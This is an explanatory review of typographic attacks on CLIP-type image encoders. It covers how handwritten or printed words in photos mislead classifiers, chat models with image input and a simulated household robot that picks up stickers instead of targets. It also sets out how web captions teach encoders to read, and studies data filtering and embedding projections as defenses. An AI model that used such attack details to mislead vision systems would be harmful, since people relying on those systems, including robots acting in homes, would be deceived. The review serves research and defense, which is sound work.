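A word like "playground" has a typical look, but the sentiment of a film review doesn't. Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, rendered sentences from two sentiment datasets as pictures, in a dozen fonts. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive from negative sentences using only the image encoder's output:

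$$y\sim\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the embedding of the picture and $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. They trained one probe per font and tested it on all the fonts.

For one of the two CLIP models, a probe trained on the font Roboto had an F1 score of 0.77 on Roboto and between 0.64 and 0.77 on the other fonts. The maximum F1 score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. Since the probe also worked on fonts that look very different, it cannot have relied mainly on the shapes of Roboto's letters.

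Two controls tested whether the probe needed meaningful text. One scrambled the characters of each sentence. The other replaced every letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, which destroys the words but keeps a consistent code, so "bad" always becomes "kjm". Probes trained and tested on these versions scored only 0.53 and 0.60. Vennam and colleagues conclude that character patterns alone can't explain the main result.

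The cipher is a weaker control than it seems because CLIP also reads nonsense less accurately than real words, so a low score could partly mean that the embedding captured fewer of the letters. A score near 0.75 doesn't require understanding whole sentences, since detecting words such as "dull" or "wonderful" would account for much of it.

The researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on sentiment. For 1,000 photo captions, they checked whether the image encoder placed the same sentences close together as the language model Llama 3 did. In the same CLIP model, agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 depending on the font, compared with 0.23 for CLIP's own text encoder and at most 0.07 for the controls. By this measure, the image encoder represents printed captions about as well as the text encoder represents typed ones.

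The experiments are good evidence that the embedding holds some of the meaning of written text, but they don't establish whether a text readout would show it. The probe learned its direction from labelled examples, and an anchor like "a negative review" may point in a different direction.

### Misleading labels on real objects

Materzyńska and colleagues also took 180 photographs of 20 everyday objects with misleading labels, using 8 words for the labels. Plain CLIP named the object correctly in only 49.4% of the photographs.

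Newer encoders do little better on these photographs. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five vision transformers trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image–text pairs. The encoders' predictions matched the object in 46.1% to 58.3% of cases and the written word in 41.1% to 53.3%. For each encoder, the two figures add up to at least 96%, so almost every wrong prediction matched the written word.

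The effect extends beyond sticky notes. Liu and colleagues used an image editor to add wrong class names to 5,000 ImageNet pictures as neon signs, street signs, watermarks and other lettering. With 100 classes to choose from, the five encoders classified 54.6% to 62.3% of these pictures correctly, compared with 74.8% to 85.3% of ordinary pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The dataset has 1,162 pictures, with 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers made a clean version of each picture by covering the writing with the note's own colour, which removed the word but kept the note. They made a third version by putting the same word back in a printed font.

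Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 encoders, each of which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten notes and 36 points with the printed ones. Their figures show that printed attacks are more effective than handwritten ones, although they describe the two as equally effective. A typical encoder with good accuracy on clean pictures chose the handwritten word in about 359 pictures and the printed word in about 495. The printed word was also chosen in 95% of the pictures where the handwritten one was.

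Legibility may explain the difference. *QuISE* (2026) found that attacks on chat models with image input work mainly through the meaning of the inserted text and much less through its appearance. This would fit with the legibility explanation, because a word has to be legible before its meaning can have an effect.

### What a wrong answer measures

The score in *SCAM* depends on only one comparison per picture. If $u$ is the image embedding, $t_o$ the anchor for the object and $t_w$ the anchor for the written word, the answer is correct when

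$$u\cdot t_o-u\cdot t_w>0 .$$

The difference can become negative because the word's cosine rises, because the object's cosine falls, or both. Here is an invented example for a clock with a note reading "taxi":

| Picture | "clock" | "taxi" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.27 | 0.16 | clock |
| With note, encoder A | 0.26 | 0.29 | taxi |
| With note, encoder B | 0.15 | 0.18 | taxi |

Encoder A gives "clock" almost the same score as before, while encoder B gives it a much lower one. The test counts the same error for both, so a fall in accuracy shows that the ranking has changed, but not that the embedding has lost the object. Even encoder B's embedding could still contain information about the clock along directions that the anchor "clock" doesn't capture.

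A result from Materzyńska and colleagues suggests that an image's embedding often keeps much of the information about the picture when a word is printed on it. They used photographs with printed words to search about 20,000 unmarked photographs for the same picture, and the correct one came first about 90% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding keeps information about objects, because colours and layout could be enough to recognise the picture.

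In the two-anchor test, the written word is also always one of the possible answers. If the vocabulary didn't include "taxi", the note could still change the ranking, as the nonsense strings did, but we can't tell from the 26-point average by how much.

### Which encoders follow the writing

The drop varied widely between encoders. OpenAI's nine original CLIP models named the object in 32% to 61% of the *SCAM* pictures. With only two options, a model at 32% chose the written word about twice as often as the object. The accuracy of 13 encoders trained on the smaller versions of a public data pool changed by less than two points when the word appeared, probably because they read too poorly for the note to affect them. Six of them were also right in only 73% to 76% of the clean pictures, so they are not good examples of robustness. Leaving out all 13 would raise the average drop to about 30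 points.

**Model size.** Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy on the attacked images. Among the encoders trained on LAION-2B, the two smallest scored 69.2% and 74.7%, the next three scored about 62% or 63%, and the largest, ViT-bigG, scored 70.9%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on another set of attacked images, where the smallest of their five encoders gave the written word 30.8% of the time and the largest 32.5%.

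**Patch size.** Westerhoff and colleagues report that smaller patches generally make encoders more vulnerable, but their comparison also includes models of different sizes. Their full results include a cleaner comparison between two versions of the same base model, with patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. The table gives each version's accuracy on the pictures with handwritten notes.

| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
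|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9% | 60.8% |
| DataComp XL | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% |

Encoders with smaller patches did worse in five of the six pairs, perhaps because smaller patches make small letters easier to read. This doesn't fully explain the result, since a higher image resolution should then also make encoders more vulnerable, and it doesn't do so consistently. OpenAI's largest vision transformer fell from 40.1% to 33.9% at a higher resolution, but a SigLIP model rose from 81.0% to 85.7% as the image width went from 256 to 512 pixels.

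**Training data.** Ten encoders with the same design but different training data scored between 68.4% and 91.8%. The amount of training also differed, so the choice of data does not explain the whole range. With data filtered by the DataComp project, accuracy was 80.1% after about 1 billion training examples and 68.4% after 13 billion from a larger version of the dataset.

The effect of filtering is clearer among encoders trained for the same amount of time on data from the same pool. One trained on data selected for captions related to ImageNet classes scored 91.8%. Another, trained on the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as the best matches, scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with CLIP passes on the older model's weakness. All these encoders were right on about 98% of the clean pictures, so object recognition explains little of the gap.

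SigLIP models do better than most but are still affected by words written into images. The 11 that Google trained on its own dataset, WebLI, scored 81% to 90%, with drops of roughly 10 to 18 points. Two multilingual versions were among the best. No ordinary CLIP model in the benchmark was trained on WebLI, so the better scores could come from the model family, the training data or both.

Westerhoff and colleagues also compared two SigLIP models with two CLIP models trained on the same data. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but nearly all of the difference came from the larger pair. In the smaller pair, SigLIP led by one point. This is weak evidence that the SigLIP design itself protects against written text. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) still describes both families as vulnerable, and makes its own encoder more robust by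 instructing it to ignore the text.

The size of the note matters too. Accuracy averaged over all 99 encoders fell as the note took up more of the picture.

### A robot that trusts one cosine

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies what happens when a machine acts on such scores. In a simulated home, a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The robot's object detector isn't sensitive to written labels, so Iranmanesh and Liu added a CLIP encoder to make the final decision. The encoder compared each detected object with the name of the target, and an object with a cosine above 0.28 was taken to be the target. In trials without an attack, the true target scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25.

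Iranmanesh and Liu then placed a sticker with the target's name closer to the robot's starting point than the target itself. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials, taking the sticker in 37 and a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker in the other three. The robot stored each label in a map of the room, so a single mistake could send it back to the sticker later. They attribute the 19 unsuccessful attacks to viewing angles and obstructions that made the text hard to see.

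These numbers are weak evidence of how often household robots would fail. Iranmanesh and Liu built the vulnerable component themselves, chose positions where the sticker was easy to see and, out of 1,199 trials, used only those in which the robot could otherwise do all or nearly all of the task. However, they also confirmed that stickers could mislead an existing navigation system based on CLIP.

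The experiment is more informative about cosines than *SCAM* because the word's cosine has to pass a fixed threshold, whereas in *SCAM* the word only has to score higher than one alternative. In most trials, a printed word scored as high as the real object, so a high cosine with "cup" could come from either a cup or the word "cup". A higher threshold wouldn't help, because it would also reject many real cups.

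### Chat models with image input

Many chat models pass the output of a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model, and they are also vulnerable to text written into images. RIO-Bench, which Waseda and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, where the model has to ignore the text and answer from the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues ran it on seven models from three recent families. Averaged over the easy, medium and hard questions, accuracy ranged from 44.4% for Gemma3-4B to 70.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 65.0%, lower than the 8B model. The scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they don't measure the effect of the text alone.

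*SCAM* includes a clean version of every picture, so accuracy can be compared with and without the written word. Westerhoff and colleagues asked chat models to choose between the object and the written word. With the word present, the accuracy of GPT-4o (August 2024 version) fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%. Gemma3-12B fell from 99.1% to 52.0%. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt made little difference.

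The LLaVA models, which are open chat models, are the most useful comparison with a text readout. According to Westerhoff and colleagues, they all use the same OpenAI encoder. When this encoder was used alone, by comparing the image's cosines to the two anchors, it identified the object in 33.9% of the attacked pictures. The LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did so in about 58%, and the 34-billion-parameter version in 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to identify the object in many pictures where the cosine was higher for the written word. But chat models of this type typically receive the outputs for all the image patches, so that information may not have been in the single image embedding that a text readout uses.

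## Studies of the training data: why these encoders learn to read

Westerhoff and colleagues found that encoders of the same design followed written words to very different degrees, depending on their training data. The usual explanation is that web captions often repeat words printed in the picture. An encoder that recognises the letters can match the picture to its caption more easily, so contrastive training rewards reading even though the loss has no explicit term for it.

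### Four bottles and four captions

Suppose a batch consists of photographs of four identical white shampoo bottles, labelled Melvo, Tarniq, Osbel and Quorin. The captions are "Melvo shampoo 250 ml" and so on. An encoder that recognises only the bottle gives every photograph the same cosine with every caption. A second encoder also picks up the printed name, which adds 0.05 to the cosine of the right pair. At a softmax scale of 100, these invented numbers give:

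| Encoder | Cosine with own caption | Cosine with each other caption | Share for own caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the bottle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Also reads the name | 0.30 | 0.25 | 98% | 0.02 |

Reading the brand names removes almost all of the loss in this example. It would remove none if all four captions said "white shampoo bottle", and it matters less when the other pictures in the batch show bicycles and beaches, because an encoder can tell those from shampoo by appearance. The brand names are meaningless, so the encoder lowers the loss by matching the letters in the picture to the spelling in the caption. This fits with CLIP's ability to read nonsense strings.

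Real pairs can look much like this. One caption in LAION-2B is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and its first four words are printed in the picture.

### How often captions repeat the writing

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured the overlap between captions and the text visible in their images across LAION-2B. They ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes text in images, on all 1.99 billion images and calculated the fraction of distinct words in each caption that also appeared in the transcription.

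DeepSolo found text in 54.6% of the images. In 33% of all images, or 61% of those with text, at least one caption word exactly matched a word in the image. (The paper's introduction gives the share of captions with a repeated word as over 90%, which the paper's table of exact matches doesn't support.) Exact matches made up 15.4% of caption words, or 30.5% with near-matches included. Counting near-matches allows for transcription errors but probably lets in some false matches. Some of the repeated words are also common ones, such as "by" and "to".

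A smaller audit by hand avoids the transcription problem. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by what connected the image to its caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visual content, no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Visual content and written text | 19.1% |
| Written text only | 20.7% |
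| Nothing | 3.7% |

The 20.7% figure comes from 500 pairs, so it could be off by about four percentage points. Many of the text-only pairs are book covers. The encoder can use little besides the letters to match these images to their captions, so these pairs should train it most strongly to read.

However, LAION isn't a neutral sample of the web, because its makers kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored at a cosine similarity of at least about 0.28. CLIP could already read text in images. Lin and colleagues tested how much the text contributed to those scores by painting over it and recalculating the similarity to the original caption. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text regions of other images.

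| Images | Average cosine with the caption |
|---|---|
| No text found | 0.322 |
| Text left in place | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for repeated words | 0.334 |

Painting over the repeated words lowered the score by 0.037, while the control lowered it by 0.002. Removing the rest of the text made hardly any further difference. A fall of 0.037 could easily change the order of the anchors in a readout. For some pairs, though, removing the text raised the score because the text was unrelated to the caption.

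So a filter based on CLIP scores is more likely to keep pairs whose captions repeat the writing in the image. Conceptual 12M, which was built with rules instead of CLIP, has less overlap: 37% of its images contain text, and 6.2% of caption words match exactly (16.8% with near-matches). The two datasets differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. It also can't explain how the first CLIP learned to read. OpenAI has not released that model's 400 million training pairs, so nobody outside the company can run the same audit.

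### Retraining on different data

The audits show a correlation within the data, and the painting experiment shows that a trained encoder's scores depend on the writing. Testing whether the overlap caused the encoder to learn to read requires training new encoders on altered data.

Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B. With 12 million pairs and a base-size vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

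| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 31.4% |
| Images without text | 37.0% |
| Images with text | 12.9% |
| Images with text, no caption word repeated | 30.2% |
| At least 30% of caption words repeated | 5.9% |
| All caption words repeated | 2.1% |

Text in the images does little harm to accuracy by itself, since the fourth subset did nearly as well as random pairs, but accuracy collapses when the captions repeat the text. An encoder that recognises objects poorly doesn't necessarily read well, so the researchers also measured the average cosine similarity between a word's text embedding and the embedding of a picture of the word on a blank background. After training on 3 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, this average was 0.096 for images without text, 0.127 for a random subset and 0.148 for images with text.

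On LAION, however, subsets with a higher share of repeated words gave no higher reading scores, which Lin and colleagues tentatively attribute to the shorter captions in those subsets. Reading scores did rise when they selected images by how much the CLIP score dropped after the text was removed.

The reading score is a doubtful measure because it is a raw cosine, and raw cosines vary between encoders for reasons such as the modality gap. An encoder trained on DataComp's large unfiltered pool of web data scored 0.338, above the 0.317 of OpenAI's CLIP, so by this measure it reads more. But Westerhoff and colleagues found that an encoder trained on the same pool named the object in 88.7% of pictures with a handwritten note, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's base model with 32-pixel patches, which means it followed the writing much less.

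Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Apple ran a better-controlled experiment in *Less is More*. They started with 1.1 billion pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. They trained the same base-size model four times with the same number of steps and batch size, changing only the data. To test the models, they printed a wrong class name on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They chose the class that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one in a 1% sample. If the sample showed no confusion, they used the class whose name had the most similar text embedding.

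| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

This is the strongest evidence that the training data cause the weakness. The random subset rules out dataset size as the explanation. The encoder trained without text lost only two points, so letters covering the object can explain very little of the 33 points the first encoder lost. Filtering had a similar effect on a larger model, raising its accuracy on the misleading pictures from 41.5% to 74.6%.

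Blurring recovered only about a third of the loss. The text detector may be part of the reason, because if it misses one of several words in a picture, blurring leaves that word in the training data, while filtering removes the whole picture. The experiment also removed all text, whether or not the caption repeated it, so it doesn't isolate overlap the way Lin and colleagues' subsets do. Together, the two studies make a good case for the overlap explanation, because one measures overlap directly and the other measures the behaviour that matters.

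Cao and colleagues also found direct signs of the incentive to read. The contrastive loss was lower on ordinary batches than on batches without text for encoders trained on the original data, but higher for encoders trained on filtered or blurred data.

Images alone can also teach an encoder features that distinguish letters and words. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained language-free vision encoders, which never see captions, on two billion web images. They then connected each encoder to a language model and tested it on questions about documents and charts. With 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training examples, the language-free encoder matched a CLIP model of the same size. Training on a larger share of images containing text helped especially. But these encoders have no text encoder, and a language model had to learn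 how to use their features. Captions that repeat the writing in an image are still the likely reason a CLIP image embedding moves towards the text anchor with the same spelling.

### Removing only the pairs that depend on reading

If the audit by hand is representative, about half of the images with text also match their captions visually, so dropping them all would waste useful data. T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) tries to keep the images that match visually. It locates the text in each image and fills the area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then uses an existing CLIP model to compare each masked image with its caption, and discards the half of the dataset with the lowest cosine similarities. Training uses the original, unmasked versions of the remaining images.

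On 64 million LAION pairs, Maini and colleagues' T-MARS filter raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small vision transformer from 20.4% without filtering to 25.8%, with the same amount of training. Removing every image whose text matched the caption gave 23.1%. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave only 20.1%, so the gain comes from masking the text before scoring. On a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the standard CLIP-score filter and 17.6% without filtering. Combining T-MARS with a second filter gave 33.8%, which is the source of the often-quoted gain of 6.5 points over CLIP filtering.

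The filter is imprecise. Of the 500 pairs sorted by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 text-only pairs, but also 50 of the 96 that matched both visually and in writing, and 76 of the 234 with no text.

To check which pairs were worth removing, Maini and colleagues added different kinds of pairs to a small artificial dataset. Text-only pairs reduced accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong image. Pairs with useful visual content helped by similar amounts whether they had matching text, unrelated text or none. For the last comparison, the researchers had to include text-only pairs in the starting mix, because without them the encoder easily treated the text as noise. They give no figures for this, but it suggests that encoders learn to read mostly from pairs that can be matched only by reading.

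Filtering with T-MARS improves the encoder's accuracy on ordinary photographs. This is evidence about what helps object recognition, but much weaker evidence about whether the encoder is less easily misled by a label in a typographic attack. By design, T-MARS keeps many images whose visible text repeats the caption, so training still rewards reading to some extent.

### What filtering costs

Cao and colleagues accept that their filtered encoder may lose the ability to read, and propose using separate software to read text. Lin and colleagues measured the loss in performance with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images as well as match them to texts. They pre-trained it on three sets of 3 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it on each task. The retrieval columns give the share of captions for which the right image ranked first.

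| Pre-training images | Questions that need reading (TextVQA) | General questions (VQAv2) | Retrieval that needs reading (TextCaps) | General retrieval (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.4% | 71.1% | 56.3% | 48.9% |
| Without text | 13.7% | 71.2% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| With text | 19.1% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 42.9% |

Removing text lowered the score by 24 points on the retrieval task that needs reading and raised it by about one point on the general one. The loss outweighs the gain for anyone who searches for products, signs or book covers. A readout would also lose useful information, because the word "pharmacy" above a door is often the best clue to what the building is. Training only on pairs with extreme dependence on text lowered BLIP's scores on both kinds of task.

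Lin and colleagues also trained a full CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text. Its reading score was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP, and its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3%. It was trained on about a quarter as many pairs as OpenAI's CLIP, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed to filtering alone.

### Newer datasets and rewritten captions

Later datasets have reduced the problem but not removed it. Westerhoff and colleagues include seven encoders with the same large design (ViT-L/14) and the same image resolution:

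| Training data | Accuracy with a handwritten note |
|---|---|
| DataComp pool, LAION-style filter | 74.9% |
| DataComp pool, no filter | 74.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 63.1% |
| LAION-2B | 62.5% |
| DataComp's own selection | 60.4% |
| DataComp pool, CLIP-score filter | 57.6% |
| OpenAI | 40.1% |

All four DataComp encoders saw 13 billion training examples, so the 17-point gap between no filter and the CLIP-score filter probably comes from the choice of data. This supports the idea that filtering data with CLIP passes on its tendency to read text in images. However, the LAION-style filter also uses CLIP scores, and it did not lower accuracy on this test. It did lower accuracy with printed words, to 59.1% from 68.6% without a filter.

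Rewriting the captions is another possible remedy, since a caption that describes the bottle's shape and colour gives the encoder other ways to find the match. But it can also make the problem worse by adding the printed name to captions that lacked it. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite the captions of a billion images, with the original caption and the title of the web page as hints. Gemini could read text in the picture and use it to correct the old caption. The new captions averaged 57 words, about eight times the original length. The name would be a smaller part of a longer caption, but the bottles in the example would still differ only in the name.

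Research on synthetic captions has mostly pursued other goals, such as better retrieval. *CLIPS* (2024) reports that its base-size model ranked the right caption first for 68.8% of COCO images, up from 62.8% for an earlier method, but this doesn't show whether the model reads more or less. The closest thing to a direct test is a pair of MetaCLIP encoders in the results of Westerhoff and colleagues, one of which is named after a recaptioning method, Altogether. The Altogether encoder named the object in 66.6% of the pictures with handwritten notes, compared with 62.3% for the standard version. When the words were printed, it named the object in 52.9%, compared with 43.4%, and still chose the printed word almost half the time. Westerhoff and colleagues don't describe how the training of the two encoders differed, so the new captions may not be the cause of the improvement.

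## What the embedding still holds when the top word is wrong

Better training data reduces errors on objects with written labels, but many encoders still rank the written word above the object. Researchers have tested whether the embedding still contains information about the object in these cases by turning embeddings back into pictures and discarding the part that encodes spelling.

### A decoder draws the labelled apple

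In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a decoder that turns a CLIP image embedding into a picture. The decoder is part of unCLIP, the system behind OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from noise and removes a little at each step until a clean picture remains, with the embedding guiding every step. The decoder can make many different pictures from one embedding. Whatever the embedding specifies should stay the same across them, while the rest varies.

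Ramesh and colleagues ran the decoder on the apple image from Goh and colleagues' typographic attacks. They also gave CLIP three labels to choose from, including "Granny Smith", the variety of apple.

| Picture | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

For the apple labelled "iPod", the decoder still generated apples most of the time and never generated an iPod. The "pizza" label is a weaker test because "apple" still ranked first.

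If the softmax scale was 100, "iPod" led by only about 0.085 in cosine similarity in the second picture, and "Granny Smith" by about 0.028 in the third. The embedding of the apple labelled "iPod" could therefore still have a high cosine similarity with "Granny Smith".

Even if the drawings are taken at face value, the test covers only one apple, and the main text doesn't say how many pictures the decoder made. The decoder has also learned what pictures look like, so it might draw an apple from an embedding that specified only a round green fruit.

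### Whether the starting noise carried the apple

A more serious objection is that the apple in these variations could have come from the decoder's starting input, even if the embedding had lost it. Instead of starting from random noise, Ramesh and colleagues ran the decoder's sampling process backwards on the original photograph, a procedure called DDIM inversion, to obtain a noise-like array, or latent. The decoder can rebuild the photograph accurately from this latent and the embedding together. Ramesh and colleagues say the latent holds whatever the decoder needs that the embedding lacks.

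The variations differ from the original because the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, give the formula for one sampling step, which can be rearranged as

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho_t}\,\hat\epsilon_t+\sqrt{\rho_t}\,z_t\right),\qquad \rho_t=\eta^2\,\frac{\beta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

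$x_t$ is the noisy picture, and $t$ counts down to 0. The decoder estimates the finished picture, $\hat x_0$, and the noise still present, $\hat\epsilon_t$. $z_t$ is the fresh noise, and $\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ come from a fixed schedule. $\rho_t$ is the fraction of the old noise that fresh noise replaces in that step, and the setting $\eta$ controls it.

At $\eta=0$ the decoder replaces none of the noise and reproduces the photograph, so the output would reveal nothing about the embedding. If there were 50 steps and $\eta=1$ replaced 5% of the noise in each, about 8% of the original noise, measured by variance, would be left at the end. At $\eta=0.5$ each step would replace only 1.25%, leaving about 53%. Ramesh and colleagues used a value above 0 for variations, but the main text doesn't give the value for the apple. Even strong fresh noise might not remove the latent's influence, because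 the decoder's first estimates depend on the latent and can fix the rough layout early.

Inverted latents keep traces of the original picture. Staniszewski and colleagues compared them with random noise in several diffusion models, measuring the strongest correlations between pixels within small patches. These averaged about 0.04 for random noise, but for inverted latents they averaged 0.126 in one model that works on images 64 pixels wide and 0.498 in another, the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF. The unCLIP decoder also works at 64 pixels before other networks enlarge the result. Some latents showed the coarse outlines of objects, so an apple-shaped outline could plausibly have survived in Ramesh and colleagues' test.

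However, an outline doesn't necessarily determine what the decoder draws. Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures from one prompt, inverted them into latents, and then generated new pictures from those latents with a different prompt, adding no fresh noise. With DeepFloyd IF, starting from the latents instead of the original noise raised the new pictures' similarity to the old prompt from 0.273 to 0.353 and lowered their similarity to the new prompt from 0.649 to 0.614. The latents made the results more like the old picture, but the new prompt still had the larger effect. If the unCLIP decoder behaves similarly, an embedding that described only an iPod should have produced at least some iPods. This makes it less likely that the latent alone explains the apples, although Staniszewski and colleagues didn't test unCLIP.

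Decoding the labelled apple's embedding from random noise would show whether the embedding itself still holds the apple. Ramesh and colleagues decoded other embeddings this way. They blended the embeddings of two images from a random latent, and they rebuilt pictures from between 20 and 320 of an embedding's principal components (its main directions of variation) with a fixed random seed. For one scene, the first components gave food and perhaps a container, and later ones gave tomatoes and a bottle. The decoder can therefore recover objects without a latent from the original photograph, but the paper doesn't report this test for the apple.

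Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, also reconstructed images without any latent from the original. They searched for a diffusion latent whose generated picture had nearly the same CLIP output features as the target image. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the reconstructions scored 0.50 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.11 for optimising the pixels directly. So CLIP's output holds a good deal of visual detail. However, the photographs had no added words, and "output features" could mean the outputs for all the image patches, which contain more than the single embedding used in a text readout.

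### Pictures that follow the writing

Other decoder experiments show that written words affect the generated picture. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Text*, wrote words on 1,000 portraits and passed them through unCLIP and three versions of IP-Adapter, which also guides a diffusion model with CLIP image embeddings. They used CLIP to score how well each generated picture matched the word. With unCLIP, the score for "hat" rose from 17.2 without the word to 23.8 with it. The scores for "flower" and "glasses" rose by 4.7 and 7.0 points.

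The effect depended on the size of the lettering. The word "hat" in 10-point type made almost no difference to the unCLIP results, while 15-point type raised the score by 5.7. Stable Diffusion 3, which processed the portraits without a CLIP image encoder, gave nearly the same scores with and without the words. The words therefore probably affect the results through the CLIP embedding.

These results are hard to compare with the apple test. Cheng and colleagues also gave the decoders a text prompt about the style of photograph, and a CLIP score doesn't show whether an image contains a drawn hat or the letters "hat". A hat is easy to add to a portrait, whereas an iPod would have to replace the apple or appear beside it. Still, the results are evidence against any general claim that written words don't affect decoders' output.

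An embedding may also contain information that a decoder fails to draw. The unCLIP decoder produces garbled signs, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not encode spelling precisely. But CLIP can read nonsense strings, which requires fairly detailed information about the letters. The decoder also mixes up the colours of two objects. Ramesh and colleagues blame the embedding for this too, but Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh later found that image embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object (*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, 2025). Applying a linear map to the text embeddings made some of this information usable for matching images with text. So the apples are evidence that the embedding contains something apple-like, but the absence of iPods is much weaker evidence that it contains nothing iPod-like.

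### Separating the word from the object

Materzyńska and colleagues avoided the problems of a decoder by working on the embedding directly. An invented example with four coordinates shows the idea:

| Vector | Looks like an apple | Looks like an iPod | Letters "apple" | Letters "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor "apple" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Anchor "iPod" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Picture of a labelled apple | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

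The picture's vector encodes both the object and the written word. Its cosine is 0.40 with "apple" and 0.52 with "iPod", so "iPod" ranks first. "Apple" ranks first by a wide margin when only the first two coordinates are used, and "iPod" does when only the last two are used.

Uselis and colleagues consider what structure an embedding needs for one fixed set of anchors to identify every concept, whatever else appears in the picture. According to their title, the representations should be linear and orthogonal, meaning that each concept adds its own term, at right angles to the others. The invented picture has this structure, but its anchors mix appearance with written text. In a real embedding, the useful directions don't line up with individual coordinates, so Materzyńska and colleagues had to learn them.

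They left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix $W$ that reduces the 512 numbers of an embedding to a smaller set. The same matrix applies to images and texts. Each training example had five parts, as in this case:

1. a photograph of a dog;
2. the text "an image of a dog";
3. a picture of the word "lamp" on a white background;
4. the text "lamp";
5. the photograph of the dog with "lamp" printed on it.

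The photographs and class names came from ImageNet. Half of the strings were English words, and the other half were random letters.

Three pairings reward attention to spelling. They match the picture of "lamp" with the text "lamp", and the printed-on photograph with each of these. Three others reward attention to the object, by matching the plain photograph with its class name and the printed-on photograph with each of those. Every pairing has a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP. Write $S$ for the sum of the three spelling losses and $V$ for the sum of the three visual ones. The researchers then trained two matrices with opposite aims:

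$$L_{\text{spell}}=S-V+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|,\qquad L_{\text{forget}}=V-S+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\| .$$

The "learn to spell" matrix brings matching strings close together and is trained to make matching objects hard to pair. The "forget to spell" matrix does the reverse. The final version of each matrix used all three losses it was meant to reduce but only one of the three it was meant to increase, which worked better than using all six.

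To choose the size of the spelling matrix, the researchers tried every multiple of 32 from 32 to 512 and measured how well each size read nonsense strings. Accuracy peaked at 64 dimensions with this training method, but spelling itself may not occupy exactly 64. The forgetting matrix worked best with 256 dimensions.

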